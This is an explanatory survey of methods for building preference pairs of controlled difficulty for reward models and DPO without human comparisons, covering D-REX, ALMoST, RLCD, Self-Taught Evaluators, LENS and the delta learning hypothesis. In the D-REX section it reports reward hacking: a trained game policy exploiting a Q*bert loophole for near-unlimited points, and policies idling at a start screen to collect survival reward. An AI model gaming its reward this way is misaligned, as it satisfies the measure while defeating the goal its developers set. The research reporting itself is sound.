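# Building preference pairs of intermediate difficulty without human labels

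## What a preference pair teaches, and what counts as a human label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response is better. Developers train language models on such pairs once the models can follow instructions, to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or how much detail to give. In the original form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read both responses and choose the better one. That is slow and expensive at scale, so researchers have looked for ways to produce pairs where they can know, or guess well, which response is better without asking anyone to compare them.

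Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." One possible response briskly tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. Another begins with sympathy, then suggests one quick run-through, a couple of points for the audience to remember, and rest. If an annotator picks the sympathetic response, it becomes the chosen response and the brisk one becomes the rejected response. The label doesn't record why the annotator made that choice or how much better the chosen response is.

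A reward model learns from many such choices to score responses. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Training raises the number for chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The reward model can then score responses that no annotator has read, and developers use those scores to train the policy, the model that writes the responses.

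### From an order to a score

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking competitors such as sports teams. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response as

$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

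where $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for the pair is $-\log P$, using the natural logarithm, and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small.

| Score difference $r_c - r_r$ | Probability of the labelled order | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

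The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4.2 means little by itself. In the table, a pair that the reward model orders correctly by 3 points adds almost nothing to the loss, while a pair that it orders wrongly by 3 points adds about sixty times as much. This large penalty is useful when the label is right, but when the label is wrong, training pushes the model strongly away from a correct score.

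As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the formula assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would instead give the closely related Thurstone model of 1927. Under the formula's assumptions, annotators disagree mostly about responses of nearly equal value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that preferences are more reliable when the difference in value is larger, and adds that the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures everything that makes preferences vary.

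When no human compares the responses in a pair, there are no annotator biases, so the original justification for the loss no longer applies, but developers still use the same loss. Errors now come from a model judge's blind spots, or from a weak generator that happened to write the better response. Sun and colleagues give some reassurance by showing that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to be useful for picking good ones. But a blind spot can produce the same mistake on thousands of pairs, and averaging over more data doesn't remove it.

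Reward modelling also gives a ranking model very few comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public chatbot arena in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, a response is typically compared with one other response, once. No scheme could estimate a separate score for each response from so little data. The reward model can still score responses because it predicts scores from features that many responses share, so what a pair teaches depends on which features differ between its two responses. The presentation pair teaches the model about warmth and, because the sympathetic response is longer, a little about length.

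Some developers have tried to record the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Lambert writes that the Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score difference, so that the reward model had to score strongly preferred responses further above the rejected ones. Lambert adds that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Preference pairs still usually record only which response was preferred, not by how much.

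### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves. The score of a response $y$ now comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the policy in training assigns to the response, given the prompt, and $q(y)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. (Papers usually write the two as $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.) The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

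$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $s$ in place of the reward model's score. The quantity $s$ is the implicit reward, which grows as training makes a response more probable than it was at the start. The substitution follows from the standard goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. Under the optimal policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

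For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the chosen response about 150 times more probable and the rejected one about 150 times less, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. They differ by 1, so the model assigns 73% to the labelled order. The difference is the same if the chosen response has become 150 times *less* probable and the rejected one about three million times less. DPO often lowers both probabilities in practice, as Lambert notes, since the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

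At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and both orders of every pair have a probability of 50%, whatever the true difference in quality. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward gives to the order opposite to the label. This probability is 0.5 at first, 0.27 once the implicit reward favours the labelled order by 1, and 0.05 at 3. A pair that the policy has learned therefore has little further effect on training, while a mislabelled pair gains weight if the policy keeps ordering it correctly.

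### Who or what supplies the label

Strictly, a human label records a person's comparison of the two responses, but the term is also used more loosely. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses "human" for an ordering already implicit in its source dataset, and states that the term does not mean raters explicitly compared the responses.

A judge label comes from a model that compares or scores the responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) established this approach in *Constitutional AI*. They showed a language model a conversation, a written principle and two responses, A and B, and asked which response fitted the principle better. They used the probabilities the model gave to A and B as training targets, which worked much better than all-or-nothing targets. When they let the judge reason step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and they got the best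 results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. Under Bradley-Terry, a target of 60% corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4, so the clamped targets still showed which response the judge preferred but removed most of its confidence.

Judges can also score each response separately. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method of sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them all with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

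In labelling by construction, the developer marks a response as better because of how it was produced, without having anyone or any model judge it. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) send the same model two versions of a prompt that differ by a word or so, for example one asking for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful reply. The response to the first version is always the chosen one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead give the same prompt to a larger and a smaller model from one family, and always choose the larger model's response. They estimate that the GPT-4o judging this replaced in the open Tülu 3 training recipe cost roughly $10,000.

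A constructed label assumes that one response is better because responses produced that way are better on average, so it can be wrong for a particular pair. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the favourable prompt doesn't guarantee the better response, because models understand instructions imperfectly and sample at random. Its remedy reintroduces a score from the model itself. Geng and colleagues concede that their own rule has the same weakness, since the smaller model sometimes answers better. How much this matters depends on label accuracy, the share of pairs whose labelled order matches the true order or a trusted stand-in for it.

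The kind of label is separate from the source of the responses. An on-policy response is one sampled from the policy being trained, not from another model. Lambert explains the case for including such responses in DPO data, which is that they direct training at wording the policy actually produces. A reward model has a similar need because it will score the policy's output. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* warns that agreement with labels on a fixed dataset does not establish reliable preferences on responses the policy writes later. Some pairs can be hard to classify as on-policy or off-policy. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model that wrote the pairs was later trained on them, but it wrote them under altered prompts. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) classes the method as off-policy, which seems fair because a model told to be harmful writes things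 it would rarely write without that instruction.

### The human input that remains

"Without human labels" can describe very different amounts of human work. The ladder below runs from most to least.

1. People compare the pairs themselves. This is the ordinary human label.
2. People compare other pairs, and a scoring model trained on those comparisons labels the new ones. Pace and colleagues spent half of a human-labelled dataset on training such a model, then sampled 64 responses to each remaining prompt and had the model pick out the best and the worst.
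3. People vote on responses for purposes of their own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, drew pairs of answers with different net votes from public forums, and got about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange alone. Nobody had asked the voters to compare the two answers in a pair.
4. People write demonstrations, which show what a good response looks like but rank nothing. The developer has to find the worse half of each pair elsewhere.
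5. People write only prompts, and perhaps some principles. For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues used slightly more than 40,000 existing conversations and 16 hand-written pairs of contrasting phrases; for helpfulness, a single pair of phrases. Geng and colleagues sit at the very bottom, with prompts from an existing dataset and two publicly released models.

Even the bottom rung hides something. The released models are themselves products of instruction training, and that training may well have involved human comparisons.

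Many projects combine several levels of human labeling. Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness, relying instead on 16 principles and 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. But their preference model also learned helpfulness from 135,296 human comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise combines constructed and human-annotated pairs in its set of 82,000. Xiao and colleagues describe the score-and-select recipe as working "without human annotations", which is true of the new pairs, but the reward model that scores them may have learned from human labels.

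### Close pairs and distant pairs

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both wrote cheerful verses about a fish circling its bowl, and it is hard to say which is better. The gap between them, meaning the difference in true quality, is small, so any label is close to random. Judges label such pairs anyway. Yang and colleagues show one in which both responses helped a user smear someone, and the judge favoured one by 58% to 42%, a wider margin than it gave most pairs in that run. If a soup recipe replaces one of the goldfish poems, the remaining poem is clearly the better response, but the policy or reward model soon learns to tell the two apart, perhaps from the topic alone, and then learns almost nothing more about poems from the pair.

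Developers have adjusted the difficulty of pairs in both directions. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave up close pairs to get more accurate labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* had a stronger model write bad responses on purpose, because its pairs would otherwise have been too easy. Xiao and colleagues varied the gap in reward-model scores, which is an estimate of the true gap in quality. Training on pairs with small gaps worked poorly, while pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy.

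## Pairing a random or weakened output with a guided one

A developer can rank two responses before generating them by giving one an advantage. A *guided output* is generated with something meant to raise its quality, such as a helpful prompt, good examples or a larger model. A *random output* comes from plain sampling without such help, sometimes with noise added. A *weakened output* is one the developer made worse on purpose. The size of the advantage roughly determines the gap in quality, so each method has a setting that makes its pairs easier or harder.

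### Adding noise to a copied policy

An early version comes from robot learning. A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations rarely does much better than its demonstrator. It could do better if it learned what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and comparing good attempts with bad ones helps it learn this. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network scores each state, such as a frame of a video game, and a demonstration's score is the sum over its states. The network is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, using these sums in place of the scores of two responses. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize the learned reward.

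T-REX needs a ranking, and human rankings of game footage were noisy. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two Atari recordings showed better play, the majority answers were 63% to 88% accurate. The resulting policies still beat the demonstrator on five of eight games. Brown and colleagues also swapped neighbours in a correct ranking for a simulated hopping robot, and found that T-REX coped with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours mostly creates errors between demonstrations of similar quality, so the 15% figure may not hold for a method that misorders demonstrations of very different quality. In a last test, they ordered demonstrations by when they occurred in training, assuming that an agent improves as it trains. On most of their robot tasks, this worked about as well as the true order.

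Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, used noise to create the ranking. Their method, D-REX, has five steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator, by predicting the demonstrator's action in each state.
2. Choose several noise levels $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. At level $\varepsilon$, the copy acts as usual most of the time, but at each step it takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$.
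3. Record several attempts, called trajectories, at each level.
4. For any two trajectories from different levels, mark the less noisy one as better.
5. Train a T-REX reward function on these pairs, then train a new policy on that reward.

The guided output here is the copy with little noise, and the setting that controls the gap is the difference between the two noise levels. The method assumes that the demonstrator, and so the copy, is better than a policy that acts at random. Brown and colleagues give a simplified model that shows why this matters. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability $c$. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best, so at noise level $\varepsilon$ the probability of picking the best action falls to about $c(1-\varepsilon)$. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is

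$$T\big(1 - c(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

and two noise levels $\varepsilon_1 > \varepsilon_2$ therefore differ by $cT(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$ expected mistakes. The gap grows in proportion to the difference in noise. It also grows with $c$, and vanishes when the copy is no better than random, because noise then has nothing to spoil.

The same model predicts how often the label will be wrong. If a copy picks the best action 60% of the time, its noise-free version makes fewer mistakes over 1,000 steps than its version at a noise level of 0.05 about 91% of the time. Over 50 steps, luck matters more and the figure is only about 62%. Raising the noise difference to 0.3 increases it to about 97%. In their robot tasks, Brown and colleagues trained on snippets of at most 50 steps and threw out every pair whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which they say made reward learning more stable.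 D-REX therefore already excluded its hardest pairs because their labels were unreliable.

D-REX used partly trained reinforcement learning agents as demonstrators, not people. Each robot task had one demonstration of 1,000 steps, and each Atari game had ten demonstrations. From these, D-REX made 100 noisy trajectories per task. Scores fell almost steadily as noise rose. The final policies beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs. The policy scored 973 against the demonstration's 188 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and 2,072 against 1,168 on the hopping robot. In the game Q\*bert, the policy found a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. The average gain across the other six games was 39%, including Pong, where the policy lost by 9.5 points on average and the best demonstration had won by 14.

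A noisy player also tends to die sooner, so the reward function might have learned only to favor long games. Brown and colleagues tested this by training policies on a reward of one point for every step survived. These policies reached about three quarters of D-REX's score on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and beat it on Pong. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can last indefinitely by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1, against 248 and 801 for D-REX. The learned reward therefore captured more than survival, though in several games survival accounts for much of the improvement.

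The noisy trajectories also never showed what happens when the player does nothing, because a player who acts at random is always busy. The learned reward often gave a little credit for staying alive, and some policies sat at the start screen collecting it. Adding four recordings of complete inactivity, ranked below everything else, fixed this. A reward function trained this way, for games or for language models, can only learn to avoid the failures that its weakened examples contain.

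Brown and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to make many comparisons. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a randomly chosen comparison rules out about half of the wrong weightings that remain, so seven such comparisons would rule out 99% of them. But pairs made with noise all contrast more competence with less, so they are not a random sample of comparisons, and a feature that is equally common at every noise level can't help to predict the label.

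Random actions don't carry over well to text. If a developer replaced a third of the words in a response at random, a reward model could learn to detect the gibberish without learning anything about helpfulness. Methods for language models instead weaken the model, the prompt or the task, so that both responses are readable.

### Larger models with better examples

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, replaced the noise levels with five configurations of LLaMA, a family of Meta models without instruction training. Such a model answers questions better if its prompt opens with sample conversations. Their method, ALMoST, relies on a rule of thumb that answers improve with the size of the model and with the number and quality of the sample conversations. Each configuration answered the same 10,000 questions, which a model had written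 from a few seeds, and ALMoST used the rule to rank the five answers to each question.

As a check on the rule, GPT-4 compared each configuration with Alpaca-7B, a model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT. It judged their answers to 80 questions, presented in both orders, for a total of 160 judgments per configuration.

| Assumed rank | Model size | Sample conversations | Wins against Alpaca-7B |
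|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion parameters | 3, specially written | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5, standard | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3, standard | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, standard | 12 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, standard | 12 |

The order held, but the gaps between configurations are very uneven. By this measure the bottom two are equally good, so a label that prefers one to the other is close to random. Both lost more than 130 times, however, so the comparison may miss a small difference between them. The quality of the sample conversations mattered most. With the specially written ones, which showed longer answers that kept closer to the question, even the smallest model won 52 times, more than the largest model did with five standard ones.

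Kim and colleagues concede that the rule is often wrong about individual pairs, and report that these errors made reward model training unstable. They therefore added two filters. A heuristic filter removes responses with phrases such as "I don't know", and removes pairs in which the chosen response is too short. The chosen response must be longer than either the rejected one or $M - S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of response length. This removes pairs in which a strong model happened to stop after a few words, but still allows the chosen response to be shorter than the rejected one.

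The other filter keeps a pair only if a separate reward model ranks the two answers in the same order as the constructed label. Kim and colleagues trained that model on about 20,000 pairs of StackExchange answers, so ALMoST uses human votes at this step. Five ranked answers to each of 10,000 questions give at most 100,000 pairs, and about 13,000 remained after filtering.

They then measured how often various reward models agreed with human choices on a set of helpfulness comparisons.

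| Training data or rule | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| All 43,835 human-labelled pairs | 71.8% |
| 11,738 human-labelled pairs, single-turn only | 65.2% |
| ALMoST pairs, both filters | 65.2% |
| StackExchange pairs alone | 63.7% |
| ALMoST pairs without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
| Always pick the longer response | 59.4% |
| ALMoST pairs without the heuristic filter | 55.5% |

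The simple heuristic filter improved accuracy the most. Without it, the reward model was less accurate than always picking the longer response. The StackExchange filter added only about two points. But a reward model trained only on StackExchange pairs, which are ranked by user votes, was as good as one trained on pairs constructed from different LLaMA configurations without that filter.

The reward model was still good enough to train a policy. Kim and colleagues used it to pick the best of four responses, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 20,000 responses chosen this way, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the resulting model to Alpaca in 55% of comparisons. Against Vicuna, a model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, it won a quarter of comparisons, tied a quarter and lost half. Its scores on a broad knowledge test fell.

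### Two prompts that differ in a few words

ALMoST changes the model and the sample conversations together, so its two responses can differ in knowledge, format and length as well as in how helpful they are. RLCD, the contrasting-prompt method of Yang and colleagues, tries to change only one thing. They give two rules for writing the prompts:

- The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality.
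- The two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible.

The first rule makes the responses differ in the quality the developer wants to teach, and the second keeps them from differing in anything else. Yang and colleagues found that a small change in wording was enough to produce a clear contrast, and they advise developers to worry more about the second rule. For harmlessness and helpfulness, they put a short description in brackets next to the label that introduces the assistant's turn. For story outlines, they varied how interesting, well-formed and relevant to the premise the outline should be, and ended both prompts with "1." so that both responses would start as numbered lists.

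The negative prompt can change a response drastically. For the user who wanted to smear someone, it produced a reply that cheerfully encouraged the claim "even though there's absolutely no justification" for it. The label is almost certainly right, but few assistants would write such a reply without the negative prompt, so training a policy to avoid it has little benefit.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and used reinforcement learning to improve LLaMA-7B. They compared the result with two alternatives. One was AI feedback, in which a judge labels two responses to the same ordinary prompt, as in *Constitutional AI*. The other was context distillation, in which the policy learns to imitate the responses to the positive prompt, without any rejected responses. They ran everything twice, once with training data from LLaMA-7B and once with data from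 LLaMA-30B, and the policy had 7 billion parameters both times.

The table gives RLCD's average score from human raters, on a scale where 4.5 is a tie and higher is better, followed by the share of examples on which GPT-4 preferred RLCD. The raters judged 200 examples per comparison and GPT-4 judged 1,000.

| Task | Against AI feedback, 7B data | Against AI feedback, 30B data | Against context distillation, 7B data | Against context distillation, 30B data |
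|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62; 84.8% | 4.71; 60.3% | 4.51; 69.7% | 4.80; 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88; 85.4% | 4.51; 47.8% | 5.73; 89.5% | 5.72; 74.9% |
| Story outlines | 5.97; 78.5% | 4.76; 35.9% | 5.67; 71.8% | 5.78; 62.2% |

With data from the 7B model, RLCD beat AI feedback easily. With data from the 30B model, human raters saw only a small difference, and GPT-4 preferred AI feedback on two of the three tasks, probably because the 30B model was a much better judge. Once a judge can label close pairs correctly, making the responses more different helps less. A test in which Yang and colleagues had the models relabel RLCD's own pairs supports this explanation. Developers now have far better judges than LLaMA-30B, so the large margins at 7B are mostly irrelevant to them.

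RLCD and context distillation use the same positive prompts, so comparing them helps show what the rejected responses add. RLCD did clearly better on helpfulness and outlines, which suggests that the policy learned something from the rejected responses. But RLCD also used reinforcement learning, while context distillation used plain imitation, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. On harmlessness with 7B data, human raters scored the methods almost equally.

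Some of RLCD's advantage may come from writing longer answers. In one example Yang and colleagues use to illustrate that advantage, a user asks what Thomas Edison invented. The context distillation policy answers "The light bulb," while the RLCD policy writes a long paragraph. The longer answer is clearly more comprehensive, as Yang and colleagues say, but it wrongly credits Edison with the video camera.

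RLCD controls the gap between the two responses only through the wording of the prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that PREADD, a decoding method that strengthens or weakens a prompt's influence on each word, could provide a numerical setting. They add that a developer with an accurate judge might make harder training examples by pushing the two responses closer together than two ordinary samples would be, but they tested neither idea.

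### A good answer to the wrong question

When a model is asked to write a bad response, the tone may make it easy to spot. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by weakening the answer's match to the question instead of its quality. A model first answers the original question normally, which gives the chosen response. It then writes a closely related question with a different meaning and answers that one well, which gives the rejected response to the original question. If the original asks how many trains leave before noon, for example, the modified version might ask how many arrive. Both answers are fluent and careful, so a judge has to check them against the question to tell which is better.

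Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a judge, a model that reasons step by step about two responses and then picks one. They took 20,582 reasoning questions from a collection of real user conversations and had a Mixtral model write the pairs. The rest of the procedure repeats in rounds:

1. The current judge, which starts as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compares each pair up to 15 times.
2. If any of its verdicts agree with the constructed label, one of them, with its reasoning, becomes a training example. If none agree, the pair is dropped.
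3. The developers train a fresh copy of the original model on these examples, and it becomes the next judge. (In the first round, Mixtral supplied the verdicts.)

Step 2 removes pairs with wrong labels, since a competent judge will rarely argue for the worse response. It also removes correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the current judge, and the procedure doesn't distinguish the two kinds. As the judge improves, it should solve more of the hard pairs, which then enter the training set. Wang and colleagues describe this as a kind of automatic curriculum.

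On RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better of two responses, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same training on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations, gave 85.6% after one round and reached 87.0% at best. Training on human labels gave higher accuracy after one round, but training on the constructed pairs kept improving the judge for longer. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2, which outputs a score without any reasoning, scored slightly higher than both, at 88.8%.

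They also compared their altered-question method with asking the model for a bad answer, which is closer to RLCD's negative prompts and the deliberately bad responses in *Nemotron-Cascade*. After one round, the judge reached 80.7% with the bad answers and 83.8% with the altered questions, both well above the starting point. The choice of questions mattered at least as much, since the altered-question method reached only 79.4% when it started with coding questions.

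Accuracy rose by 25 points on RewardBench's hard chat questions and by 22 points on safety, but by less than 3 on reasoning, even though every training question was a reasoning question. The judge trained on human labels reached 86.7% on reasoning after one round, while the judge trained without them reached 81.0% after five. The reasoning gain may have been small because altered questions teach a judge to notice when a response doesn't address what the user asked, but do little to help it find a mistake in a response that does. On MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with human preferences between chatbot answers rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

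Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs a capable judge model already reasonably aligned with human preferences. They didn't try it on small models.

### Choosing the gap with a number

In the language model methods so far, the developer can adjust the gap only by rewording a prompt or swapping a model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, put the quality they want into the prompt as a number. They ask a model for an answer worth 10 out of 10 to get the chosen response, then ask the same model for an answer worth some lower score to get the rejected one. They developed this method for small models, which they had found to be poor judges. When Mistral-7B scored its own responses out of 5, it gave about 80% of them a 4, so the scores could hardly be used to rank them.

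An independent reward model gave higher average scores to responses written for higher requested scores. This measurement is better evidence that the chosen responses are better than the proof Xu and colleagues offer, which assumes that the scores as the model interprets them track true quality. That assumption is most of what a sceptic would doubt. The model sometimes wrote that it was about to give a 10-point answer, which would reveal the label, so Xu and colleagues removed responses containing such phrases.

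This control let them test whether the gap should change during training. They trained Mistral-7B in three rounds with a variant of DPO, generating new pairs from the current policy each time. The target score for the rejected response stayed at 3 in one version and rose each round in the other, so that the pairs became harder. (Their description of the method gives the rising targets as 3, 5 and 9, but their results list 3, 5 and 7.) They measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

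| Round | Rejected score fixed at 3 | Rejected score rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 25.9% |

Two more rounds of training achieved almost nothing with a fixed target, but the policy kept improving with a rising one. This is consistent with DPO giving little weight to pairs the policy already orders correctly. However, the difference is only about two points, and the final MT-Bench scores were 5.9 and 6.0 out of 10, which could easily be chance. The policy had also been trained for a round on an existing preference dataset beforehand, and Xu and colleagues report that this gave larger improvements. The result therefore supports moving to harder pairs once a policy has learned the easy ones, but leaves open whether a developer should start with them.

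Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, control the gap without writing new text. Their method, LENS, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text internally. It starts from 1,000 ordinary labelled preference pairs, so it expands a small labelled dataset but still needs one. A small network learns to compress the embedding of each response into 16 numbers and to rebuild the embedding from them. LENS then adds random noise to the compressed forms of both the chosen and the rejected response, rebuilds the embeddings, and treats the results as new pairs with the old labels. Unlike D-REX, LENS uses noise to create variety and takes the order from the original pair.

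Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap in a new pair is at least the original gap minus two terms, one that grows with the amount of noise and one that grows with the network's error in rebuilding embeddings. A pair with a large gap can therefore tolerate more noise before its label becomes unreliable, while the preference order of a close pair may flip.

Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored its choice. Using LENS to expand 1,000 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness eightfold raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. Generating and labelling new text instead, and training a full language model on it, raised the score from 1.49 to 1.93, and producing the data took 18 times as long. Because the new LENS pairs have no text, they can train a reward model that takes embeddings as input, but not a policy through DPO.

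LENS has two settings that affect difficulty, and both worked best at moderate values. One controls how strongly training pushes apart the compressed versions of chosen and rejected responses. A small push helped, but a strong one made the reward model worse, and Tao and colleagues suggest that the pairs had become too easy for it to learn much from. The other setting is the variance of the noise. At 0.001, the new pairs were nearly copies of the old ones, and the score was 1.63. The score rose to 1.96 at 0.01 but fell to 1.51 at 1.0, because the noise no longer preserved which response was better.

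## Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Model size is the simplest source of a known gap because the developer needs only two models from the same family, with no special prompt or altered question. Kim and colleagues ranked responses partly by model size. Geng and colleagues used size alone. Their proposed explanation for why this can work, the delta learning hypothesis, is that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when it already writes better ones than either.

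They propose that there are natural pairs on which preference training makes the policy better than the chosen response, even though training the policy to imitate that response, known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), doesn't help or makes the policy worse.

The idea came from a pilot with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. Geng and colleagues removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard, then trained newer Llama models on the rest. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

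### A test with bold headings

To test the hypothesis on something they could count, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9. They had the same model write versions with an exact number of headings, checked the counts automatically, and trained the model on 16,384 examples.

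| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

No response in the DPO pairs had more than three headings, but training the policy to prefer three headings to two raised its heading count to 81. The policy had learned to write more headings rather than exactly three. Reversing the pairs reduced the count, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the direction of the difference caused the effect. In one example, the trained policy put almost every word in bold. A policy can therefore go beyond its data, but such pairs contain no information about where it should stop.

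A second test concerned general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related 3B model answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but reversing the pairs lowered the average, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

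### The full recipe

The original Tülu 3 preference data came from a pool of 22 models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scored their responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced everything else. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, for 264,806 prompts. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o gave the new chosen responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original ones.

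| Preference data | Chosen model's own average on 11 benchmarks | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead is best read as a tie, especially since Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds, following the Tülu 3 developers' practice.

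The averages also understate the chosen model's strength. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against the policy's 31.2, and it beat the policy on seven of the eleven benchmarks. The other four are a better test of the hypothesis, and the policy improved on all of them, though by less than a point on two. The clearest case is IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 there, and the policy rose from 71.3 to 78.6. Similarly, Llama 3.2 3B was marginally worse than the policy at school maths problems, but training the policy to prefer its answers to the 1B model's raised the policy's accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%.

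Geng and colleagues found no single quality that separated the two Qwen models' answers. In one pair, a student brings 30 cupcakes and gives one to everyone in the class. The 3B model correctly answers that 4 are left, while the 1.5B model leaves out the teacher and the aide and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail, or shows its reasoning where the smaller one writes only "Yes".

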